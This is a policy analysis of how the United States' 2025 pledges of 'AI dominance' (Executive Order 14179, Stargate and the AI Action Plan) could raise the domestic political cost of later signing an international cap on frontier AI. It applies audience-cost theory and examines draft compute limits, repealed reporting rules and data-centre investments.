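# United States "AI dominance" language of 2025 and the domestic cost of a later agreement to limit frontier AI

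## What a cap on frontier AI is, and how a public pledge can make it costly

In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration made global dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) the stated policy of the United States, through an executive order, the announcement of the Stargate data-centre venture and an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Meanwhile, researchers began drafting international agreements to restrict the technology. A president who has promised dominance and later signs such an agreement can expect objections from voters, members of Congress and technology companies. Some would object to a limit on AI whoever signed it, while others might have accepted it from a president who had not promised the opposite. The backlash against the broken promise is therefore separate from opposition to the limit itself, though the two are easy to confuse.

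### Forms that a cap could take

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Restraint is any deliberate decision by a country to develop frontier AI more slowly or less far than it could, including a decision that one government makes alone and can reverse at any time. A cap is restraint that countries agree to and are bound by.

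The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The draft prohibits new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and does not restrict smaller runs. The limit is severe because developers had already passed it by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 top-grade AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

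A ceiling on computation does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of computation can produce. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that this is true even of ceilings below the level in common use. Scher and colleagues add limits on research for the same reason. It is hard to define which research to prohibit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers research that advances AI capabilities and research that would undermine verification, such as methods for training a model across scattered sites, but takes no position on exactly where the prohibition should end.

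Governments could also limit the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes them as domestic legislation and rejects a pause. The limits would become a cap only if the United States and another country agreed to observe them.

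How long a cap lasts may affect its domestic reception as much as how strict it is. Finke surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found that they mostly set out how a single state could leave. None specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume, plus a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. A president could present such a limit as a pause in the race, which would be much harder to do with a permanent ban.

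The agreement's legal form determines who can block it. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate, so 34 senators can defeat it if all 100 vote. An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president makes without that vote. Senators who oppose it can still hold hearings and campaign against the president, but they lose their most direct way to stop it.

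### Why breaking a public commitment costs support

The theory of "audience costs", the support a leader loses at home by backing down from a public confrontation, comes from the study of military crises. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a war of attrition between two leaders, each of whom can at any point go to war, raise the stakes or give way. The longer the confrontation has lasted, the more support a leader loses by giving way. The prospect of this loss makes a threat believable, because a leader who did not care much about the dispute would be unwise to risk it. An adversary who sees the potential loss grow therefore learns something about how far the leader will go. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is less likely to back down.

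*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) sets out the logic as a short game. Leader A demands something from Leader B. If B refuses, A can fight, with an expected payoff of *w*, or back down, with a payoff of *d*, which represents the reaction at home to yielding after a challenge. If *d* is lower than *w*, A prefers to fight, so B believes the threat and gives way if the prize is not worth a war. If *d* is higher than *w*, A is bluffing and B can safely refuse.

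Scholars have disagreed even about the sign of *d*. In Fearon's account, it is negative. Tomz also describes two other views. In one, *d* is about zero because citizens judge only how the dispute turned out. In the other, it is positive because the public rewards a leader who tried before conceding. For AI, *d* would be positive if a president gained credit for racing hard before bargaining.

Words are only one way to make a commitment credible. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs, in grand strategy as well as in crises. A leader ties hands by creating audience costs, which the leader suffers later if they do not follow through. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the outset, for instance on mobilising troops, that cannot be recovered whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, although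 this raises the risk of war.

A speech promising dominance in AI belongs to the first category and public spending on data centres mostly to the second, but the categories overlap. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army both costs money and improves the odds of winning. Building data centres likewise costs money and makes staying in the race more attractive. Any resulting reluctance to accept a cap is not an audience cost, because it would exist even if no president had promised anything.

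Scholars disagree about whether leaders often tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders avoid it, choosing flexible wording and preferring to sink costs, because a binding commitment could drag them into the wrong war. The argument covers only commitments to fight. A president who promises to win a technology race runs no comparable risk when giving the speech, and so has less reason to choose words carefully.

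### Separating the two costs

Fearon's 1994 article already separated the price of conceding the issue at stake, which is the same whenever the leader concedes, from the additional costs that build up during the crisis. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, drew a similar line for international agreements, between a "policy effect" (people dislike what the leader did) and a "consistency effect" (people dislike that it contradicts a promise). For a cap on frontier AI, the two quantities are:

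- Policy cost = approval of a president who signs no cap, minus approval of a president who signs one, when neither made a prior pledge.
- Audience cost = approval of a president who signs a cap without having made a pledge, minus approval of a president who signs the same cap after pledging dominance.

The figures below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. They give the percentage of the public that approves of the president.

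| Invented example | Public dislikes the cap | Public likes the cap |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge, no cap | 50 | 50 |
| No pledge, cap | 44 | 55 |
| Dominance pledge, then the same cap | 40 | 51 |
| Policy cost | 6 | −5 |
| Audience cost | 4 | 4 |
| Total loss | 10 | −1 |

In both columns, the president loses four points for breaking the pledge. Where the public dislikes the cap, that loss comes on top of another six points. Where the public likes it, the president still ends one point up. The right-hand column assumes public support for limiting AI, which Finke considers plausible in the United States and Britain.

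Opinion polls taken before and after a signing would not yield these numbers. Suppose the dominance pledge had lifted approval from 50 to 53 percent before the president signed the unpopular cap. The polls would then show a 13-point fall, but only four of those points would be audience cost. History is also an unreliable guide because of what Tomz calls strategic selection bias. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down tend not to back down, so the cases that occur are disproportionately those in which the punishment is light. A president who feared a revolt over a cap would not sign it, so nobody would observe the revolt.

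Tomz responded by describing invented crises to survey respondents, telling some that the president stayed out and others that the president made a threat and then backed down. Chaudoin objects that the two groups differ in more than consistency. A dove, who favours conciliation, may disapprove of the president for making the threat at all, while a hawk, who favours confrontation, may have wanted the country to fight. The formula for AI has the same problem. Someone who always thought the race reckless may disapprove of the president for having promised to win it, and that disapproval would count as audience cost although it has nothing to do with inconsistency.

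Dominance language can also raise the policy cost of a cap, an effect the formula misses. Years of official statements that the country must win may persuade people that any limit is dangerous. They would then oppose a cap from any president, including a successor who never made the promise.

### What a pledge needs in order to bind

A pledge has to be clear enough for people to recognise when a leader has broken it. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. It stresses that leaders usually stay vague about the time, place and nature of their response. A promise to train the world's largest model by a given date would be easy to check. But "dominance" could mean the best models, the most chips, the largest share of the world market or the strongest military applications, and a cap might affect only one of these.

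The public also has to know whose pledge it is. A president can hardly disown a promise made in person, but can more easily blame an adviser or a predecessor for a line in an agency document. When Tomz asked British members of parliament about leaders who back down, some thought dictators were more exposed to blame than elected leaders, because elected leaders could shift part of it onto others.

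A public pledge creates an audience cost only if some audience cares about it and can act when it is broken. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, specifies that domestic groups must have the means and the incentive to punish the leader together, and must regard backing down as worse than never having made the threat. The general public is only one possible audience. Weeks notes that Fearon's list ranged from kings and rival ministers to Senate committees. For a cap on AI, a few senators or large donors could matter more than a national majority with no firm view. Their opposition is an audience cost only if they care about the promise itself, whereas a chip company that loses sales under a cap will fight it regardless of what the president said in 2025.

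These groups must also be able to see the breach. A signed agreement with China would be easy to notice, while a decision to delay approvals or spend less on research might go unnoticed for years. A cap is therefore more likely to incur audience costs than looser kinds of restraint.

Finally, the leader must have no excuse that the audience will accept. Snyder and Borghard list several that have served in past crises: the threat did not cover that type of event, the opponent made concessions elsewhere, or less demanding measures had already carried out the threat. New information can also be an excuse. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat against Nicaragua when it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. A president who signs a cap could say that American models still lead under it, that China has accepted inspections, or that recent models proved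 more dangerous than anyone knew in 2025. It is uncertain whether these explanations would satisfy people who wanted to win the race, but they are easy to construct, especially if the original pledge was vague.

### Differences between a crisis threat and a dominance goal

Snyder and Borghard observe that work on audience costs deals mainly with specific threats made during a crisis, and generally not with public commitments made well in advance. In a crisis, a leader threatens to act if the other side does a particular thing. If the other side does it and the leader does nothing, everyone can see the failure within days. A promise of AI dominance has no such trigger, and no deadline. A government can pursue dominance for years, falling behind in one respect and pulling ahead in another, without the promise ever clearly failing. In Fearon's account, audience costs also rise with each step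 of a public confrontation, and it is unclear whether repeating a goal in speeches has the same effect. The 1997 article's reference to grand strategy suggests that the idea can apply to long-term goals, but how strongly it applies to them is much less certain.

In most research on international agreements, a leader makes a promise by signing, and the audience punishes the leader for violating it later. Here, signing a cap would break an earlier promise made at home. Once the president had signed, the cap would become a new commitment, and leaving it could bring another penalty. Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. Dominance language might therefore make it harder for a president to agree to a cap without making it easier to withdraw later.

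The largest difference is that a mutual cap also binds the rival, whereas a leader who backs down in a crisis leaves the opponent with what they were fighting over. Scher and colleagues treat this as essential because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Binding the rival ought to soften the charge of weakness, but it does not remove it, because an equal limit takes more from the country that is ahead. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. For someone who took the 2025 promise at its word, that lead was the goal, and it would still be lost if China signed the same agreement.

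## The January 2025 executive order on American AI leadership

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House 2025). The order, a written instruction to the federal government, made dominance in AI the declared policy of the United States. It takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

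### The clauses of the order

In Section 1, which states the order's purpose, Trump credits American success in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs. He calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and commits to removing policies that obstruct innovation so that the country can keep its global leadership.

Section 2, a single sentence, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. "Sustain" implies that the United States was already dominant in January 2025, so the pledge is partly to keep that position. Because the sentence presents dominance as a means to these three aims, a president who concluded that unlimited development endangered national security could cite that aim in favour of a cap. Critics could reply that Trump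 had already chosen dominance as the way to achieve it.

Section 3 of the order uses a definition of AI from existing law. The definition, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This includes both frontier AI, which the order never mentions separately, and a bank's credit-scoring software.

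Section 4 gave the president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to submit a plan for achieving the policy. The deadline was 22 July 2025, and the resulting AI Action Plan came out that month.

Section 5 required the same advisers to review all agency actions under Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action that was inconsistent with the dominance policy or obstructed it. If that took time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The word "dominance" has a direct legal effect only here, as the test for which of Biden's measures should go. The order contains no measure of dominance, so officials had to use their own judgement in applying the test. The budget office also had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.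 The OECD's *Executive Order 14179* (2026), an entry in its registry of AI policies, dates the replacements to April 2025, after the deadline.

Under the standard provisions in Section 6, the order depends on existing law and available funds, and creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A company that lost business under a cap on frontier AI could not sue on the ground that the president had promised dominance.

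### Which order revoked Biden's

Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House 2025). Order 14110 is one of 78 items on that order's list, among measures on diversity, climate, immigration and public health. Accounts of Order 14179, which came later, often mistakenly credit it with the revocation, including the OECD entry and the administration's own fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House 2025). Trump confirmed the sequence in a letter to Congress in March 2025.

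Trump had promised before taking office to repeal Biden's order, and he did so through Order 14148 before making dominance official policy. The stated purpose of Order 14148 mentions neither AI nor dominance. The end of Biden's safety measures is therefore poor evidence of what the dominance pledge caused. But the two are now linked in public statements. In an order of December 2025, Trump wrote that he had revoked Biden's policy "pursuant to" Order 14179. A president who restored parts of Order 14110 to support a cap might now also appear to be abandoning the dominance pledge.

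### The lost reporting duty

To enforce a cap on training computation, a government must know who is carrying out very large training runs and where. Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House 2023), had begun to supply that information. It concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

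In section 4.2, the Biden White House directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing such a model or intending to. Companies had to disclose:

- current and planned training, and how they secured it;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and how the holders protected them;
- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

Until Commerce set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a cluster theoretically capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. Running constantly at that speed, such a cluster would take 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

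The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that Biden had stretched the Act, which presidents had traditionally used to boost production, build stockpiles or secure priority for physical goods. Commerce answered in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that the Act expressly allows the government to gather information for industry studies, and that the armed forces needed to know whether they could rely on the new models. That is a reasonable defence of reporting, but it would be a weaker defence of using the same power to enforce a limit on training, because the declared aim was to help the defence industry use AI.

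Commerce collected the first reports through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, that would have made reporting quarterly. Companies would have declared any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months, then answered the department's questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and possibly none. The rule was not yet final when Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

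The end of the reporting duty was a limited loss for a future cap. The duty did not limit anyone's training, and its main threshold was 100 times the level above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit new runs, so most of the training that their agreement bans would never have appeared in a report. The advance notice was more useful, since an inspector who learns of a run six months ahead can still prevent it. A president who wanted that notice again would have to rebuild the system, and companies that had stopped reporting would probably resist. But the Defense Production Act does not depend on Biden's order, so a later president could demand the same reports for as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

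Order 14110 had also instructed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Biden based this on emergency powers under a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks declared in 2015. Trump told Congress in his letter that the emergency remained in effect, so that legal basis outlasted the order too.

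Biden's order had also committed the government to promoting AI safety "with other nations, including our competitors", and Order 14179 contains nothing comparable. Biden's commitment fell well short of an offer to negotiate limits, but officials who wanted to talk to China could cite it.

### How new the wording was

Trump had made American leadership in AI official policy in his first term, with Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House 2019). Biden did the same in October 2024 with the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House 2024). Both texts overlap considerably with the January 2025 order and with each other.

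| | Goal | Purpose or test of success | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 2019 | "Sustain and enhance" the US "leadership position" in AI | Scientific discovery, economic competitiveness, national security | Collaborate with allies, open markets, keep key technology from adversaries |
| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI | "Preeminence" of US technology, and leadership on global norms | Build a framework for international AI governance |
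| Trump's order, 2025 | "Sustain and enhance" America's "global AI dominance" | Human flourishing, economic competitiveness, national security | Nothing specific |

The verbs and two of the three goals in the 2025 order's policy sentence come from the 2019 order. The fear of losing ground also predates the 2025 order, since Biden's memorandum warned that giving up the country's technological edge would greatly harm national security.

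Order 14179 uses "leadership" in its title and purpose and "dominance" in its policy sentence. "Dominance" is the stronger word, because it suggests a superiority that rivals cannot challenge, whereas a country can lead by a small margin or lead others into an agreement. But since the order uses the two words almost interchangeably, the change of word alone is weak evidence that Trump was promising more than before.

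Biden's memorandum counted success in shaping international norms as part of American leadership, alongside technological preeminence, so a president could have presented a cap on frontier AI as a form of leadership. Order 14179 significantly omits norm-shaping. A president who signs a cap now would have to argue that it serves dominance itself or one of the order's three stated ends: human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security.

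The earlier texts also make the audience cost harder to estimate. The baseline described earlier is a president who had made no pledge, but official policy had promised American leadership since 2019, so any president who agreed to give up the American lead would have contradicted it to some degree. The language of 2025 added only the further penalty for having promised "dominance", which may be small.

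### How far the order binds a president

Order 14179 hardly constrains a president legally, because a president can revoke an executive order alone, at any time, without giving reasons. Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump said he had cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once, and he cancelled more.

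A president might not need to revoke the dominance order to sign a cap. None of the order's instructions to officials concerns treaties, negotiations with China or limits on training. The review in section 5 covers only actions taken under Order 14110, so a new rule to implement a cap would fall outside it if the rule rested on a different legal basis.

Trump kept repeating the pledge, so removing it from official policy would take more work. Counsel Stack's copy of the US Code includes a November 2025 order that describes a race for "global technology dominance" and a December 2025 order that restates the policy sentence almost word for word. The December order adds that the country will achieve dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. Its immediate targets were state laws, but the phrase would be hard to reconcile with a cap, which would burden the leading companies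 heavily.

The policy leaves room for voluntary government review of frontier models. Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, so that officials can assess how useful the models are for cyberattack and defence. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier version asked for 90 days, and that the administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation. In *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026) quotes Trump as explaining the delay by saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

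Defense One describes the final order as forbidding agencies to impose licensing. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* (2026) describes a narrower provision, under which the order may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence. That provision would not prevent Congress or a later president from creating one.

Specialists disagreed on whether Trump had changed course. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), called the new order a notable departure from a deregulatory approach. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saw broad continuity because the reviews remained voluntary. It also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Trump took these steps without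 revoking Order 14179.

The companies' objections and Trump's concern for the American lead were the obstacles to the stricter draft. Both are closer to policy costs than audience costs, since neither depends on anyone punishing a broken promise. The case is weaker evidence about a binding cap, which would require far more of companies than a voluntary review.

### The order as a public pledge

Of the five conditions for a pledge to bind, the order meets one well, because the pledge is plainly Trump's own. He signed the order, and the fact sheet went further than the legal text by calling dominance a "commitment of the United States". A successor could disown the pledge far more easily than Trump could, particularly one from the other party.

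The promise of dominance does much worse on clarity. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters on the withdrawal of a planned rule on chip exports, quoted a former official who attributed the withdrawal to differing views inside the administration on how to achieve "global AI dominance". If officials disagree about what the goal requires, voters can hardly be expected to recognise when a president abandons it. Everyone would see a signed cap, but people could still argue about whether it broke this promise.

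Few voters will have read a two-page order, so companies, officials and members of Congress are the most likely to invoke it, and they do not all want the same thing. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed the June 2026 order and wanted a law to make such reporting mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). His position does not amount to support for a cap, but it suggests that some in Trump's party would not treat every new restriction as a betrayal. A president could answer those who did object by citing the January 2025 order's policy sentence and defending a cap as necessary for national security.

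## The Stargate announcement

Two days before signing the dominance order, Trump announced Stargate, a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI. Data centres are harder to undo than an executive order, because owners, lenders, workers and towns come to depend on the income from them.

### The White House event

Three business leaders joined Trump at the White House on 21 January 2025: Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Trump described Stargate as a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion and create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately" (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*). Son promised to start investing $100 billion right away, with the goal of investing the full $500 billion over the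 next four years, within Trump's term.

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with SoftBank, described the funding more cautiously, saying that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion. The statement went further than Trump on jobs and national purpose, promising hundreds of thousands of jobs, infrastructure that would "secure American leadership in AI", and a strategic capability to protect the United States and its allies. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates, were the other initial investors.

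Trump's remarks about China were milder than the order that followed. He called China a competitor and said the money would normally have gone there, but he did not mention dominance or an AI race. His stated aim was to keep the technology in the United States, and a cap binding both countries would not contradict that. But he also said the data centres would power the next generation of AI advances, and a strict cap would prevent some of those. Other politicians soon used the language that Trump had not. When the companies announced five more sites at an event in Texas that September, Fortune (2025) quoted Senator Ted Cruz as saying that America would beat China in the race for AI.

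### Private money and government help

Trump offered to use emergency declarations to let the companies generate electricity at their own sites, but he pledged no federal money. When asked about a Biden order that opened federal land to data centres, he said he would keep it.

The government's most tangible contribution came later, in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has leased a campus partly on Energy Department land at a former uranium enrichment plant. According to Newsday, the plant was on a list of 16 federal sites where the department could invite technology companies to build.

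Son told Trump that the partners would not have decided to invest if he had lost the election. The project's history makes this doubtful. RTÉ pointed to a March 2024 report that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data-centre project, including a supercomputer called Stargate. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research institute Epoch AI's data-centre directory, dates the first land clearing at the Texas site to May 2024. At least some of the investment, and the interests that came with it, would therefore exist without Trump's pledge.

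### The dispute over the funds

Within hours, Elon Musk, then a Trump adviser and the founder of the rival AI company xAI, wrote that Stargate's backers did not have the money. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025) called this an early rift inside the White House. Musk also claimed that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Altman said this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site. Trump dismissed the criticism, saying Musk disliked someone in the deal. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told Americans to take the word of Trump and the chief executives, which made Trump partly answerable for a promise made by private companies.

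CTV News noted that the companies had not disclosed how they would contribute the funds, but they could still borrow or bring in other investors. Musk turned out to be partly right. According to The Decoder, the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres more than a year later, and lenders had refused to finance sites that OpenAI tried to build itself. Construction went ahead because other companies paid for it.

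### Progress by late 2026

By spring 2026 OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture and was leasing capacity from others, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. The company now describes Stargate as an umbrella for its computing strategy. In April it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts (GW) of US capacity by 2029. "Securing" means signing contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

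Much less was running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed seven US sites that April and found only one in operation.

| Site | Planned capacity (GW) | Hardware owner | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Oracle | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | Late 2028 |
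| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank | Unknown |

By 1 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all eight buildings at Abilene were running, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Abilene accounts for about an eighth of the capacity planned across the seven sites. It is already one of the largest AI data centres in the world, and OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model there.

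Plans have changed repeatedly. Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to The Manila Times' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* (2026). Microsoft took the adjacent site. OpenAI also paused a British project and gave up a lease in Norway, and Microsoft took over the lease.

The largest commitment came in August 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced the Pike County deal, a 20-year lease for about 8 GW of computing capacity, with construction lasting until 2032. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development* cites a New York Times estimate of up to $500 billion for the build-out, which would equal the original pledge for the whole country.

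OpenAI owns little of this. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that OpenAI had no debt and had made just $46 million of capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, but had committed to about $665 billion of purchases, mostly computing. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure through 2030. It had given investors a target of about $600 billion in February, but Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the two figures may cover different things. Both figures include computing outside the Stargate sites.

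### Why investment binds differently from words

Trump sank almost no costs, in Fearon's sense, at the Stargate event, because the money was private. Past spending by itself also gives a company no reason to oppose a cap, because the $31.2 billion spent at Abilene is gone whether or not the president signs one. A cap threatens the future rent, wages and taxes from the site.

Opposition from people who would lose that income is a policy cost. Trump's pledge adds to this cost only to the extent that his help with land and power led to more construction than would have happened without it.

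The Pike County data center campus shows who could lose from an agreement to limit frontier AI. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own the campus and plans to build a $33 billion power plant to supply it. The chipmaker Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and no other tenant appears (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion to cover any fall in the site's value. OpenAI expects the project to generate hundreds of millions of dollars in state and local taxes over its lifetime, with the property taxes going mainly to public schools. It also expects 35,000 construction jobs, and a group of building unions has signed a memorandum with the developers.

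The date of a cap would greatly affect its cost and who opposed it. OpenAI starts paying rent only as finished capacity becomes available, and the first 800 megawatts are due in 2028. A cap in 2027 would mostly cancel income nobody had yet received, whereas one in 2032 would harm a working business with debts to repay. Construction workers have the most to lose while building continues. Only 2,500 long-term jobs will remain afterwards, so the main opponents would then be the owners and their creditors.

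So far, when OpenAI has withdrawn from a site, another tenant has usually taken its place, as Microsoft did in Texas and Norway. A cap would make replacements harder to find, because it would reduce every AI company's need for training capacity at once. Some of OpenAI's competitors face a similar risk. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic's cloud commitments could squeeze its margins if customer demand slows.

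Many local residents would not see a halt as a loss. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and Epoch AI also reports opposition to the Michigan site. The $165 billion New Mexico project has met protests and court disputes, according to Darth Sahara's *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико* (2026). OpenAI is considering calling its data centres "compute campuses" to win people over, Hale reported in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (2026).

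### Which caps would strand the data centres

A cap would often leave the data centres in use, because the same chips can train new models or run existing ones for customers. OpenAI says it is leasing the Pike County capacity for both purposes. This weakens the argument that investment is a barrier to a cap, which depends on the data centres sitting idle.

A ceiling on training computation would affect only the first use, but could affect it severely. Epoch AI puts Abilene's theoretical peak at 2.02 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. At that speed, the campus would reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in a little over eight minutes. Real training is slower, but even at a third of the peak speed, reaching the limit would take less than half an hour. Nobody needs a campus of that size for such small runs, so under this limit its value would depend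 almost entirely on running existing models. A ceiling of 10<sup>28</sup> operations would barely affect Abilene, which would need 57 days at peak speed to reach it. It could still restrict larger campuses.

Customers might not use all the computing capacity that training no longer needed. OpenAI argues that better models attract more use, which pays for more computing. If models stopped improving, businesses could keep finding new uses for them for years, but companies selling similar models would probably have to cut prices. The sites due in 2028 and later would be most at risk, because their owners are counting on demand that does not exist yet.

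| Form of cap | Finished data centres | Unfinished sites |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling on training computation | Can still run existing models | At risk if demand grows slowly |
| Limit on the capabilities of new models | Can still run existing models | At risk if demand grows slowly |
| Waiting period between models | Little affected | Possible delays |
| Ban on new data centres | Keep operating, perhaps at higher prices | Stranded |
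| Compulsory shutdown of chips | Stranded | Stranded |

A ban on new data centres would divide the industry. Texas showed this on a small scale when it froze new permits in 2026. In *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, Industrial Info Resources expected the freeze to have little effect on the nearly $90 billion of projects already under construction. But according to Stan (2026), in *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision*, it could push the final investment decision on a planned Chevron data centre for Microsoft to 2027. A national ban would hurt SB Energy because most of its Ohio campus has not been built yet. Oracle might gain at Abilene, because finished capacity would become scarcer, but it would lose at its unfinished sites.

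Some of the value would survive even a compulsory shutdown. The new power plants in Ohio will connect to the grid, so they could sell electricity to other customers. Selling it would be harder in Shackelford County and New Mexico, where the developers plan on-site gas microgrids.

A president could therefore avoid much of the investors' opposition by limiting only training and letting finished data centres keep running existing models. This would be harder to enforce than a shutdown, because the chips would still be in place and could exceed a low training limit within minutes. Inspectors would need to monitor continuously what each site was computing.

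## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and the promise to win the race

In July 2025 the administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its main policy document on AI. The January order and Trump's remarks on Stargate had not described AI as a race, though Vice President JD Vance came closer to doing so in Paris in February. The metaphor matters for a later agreement to limit frontier AI because voters who could not define dominance may still think they know what it means to stop running in a race.

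### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance addressed the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies, on 11 February. PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* calls it his first major policy speech as vice president. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. The Spectator's *Read*, a transcript, leads with his remark that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes his promise to keep American AI "the gold standard worldwide".

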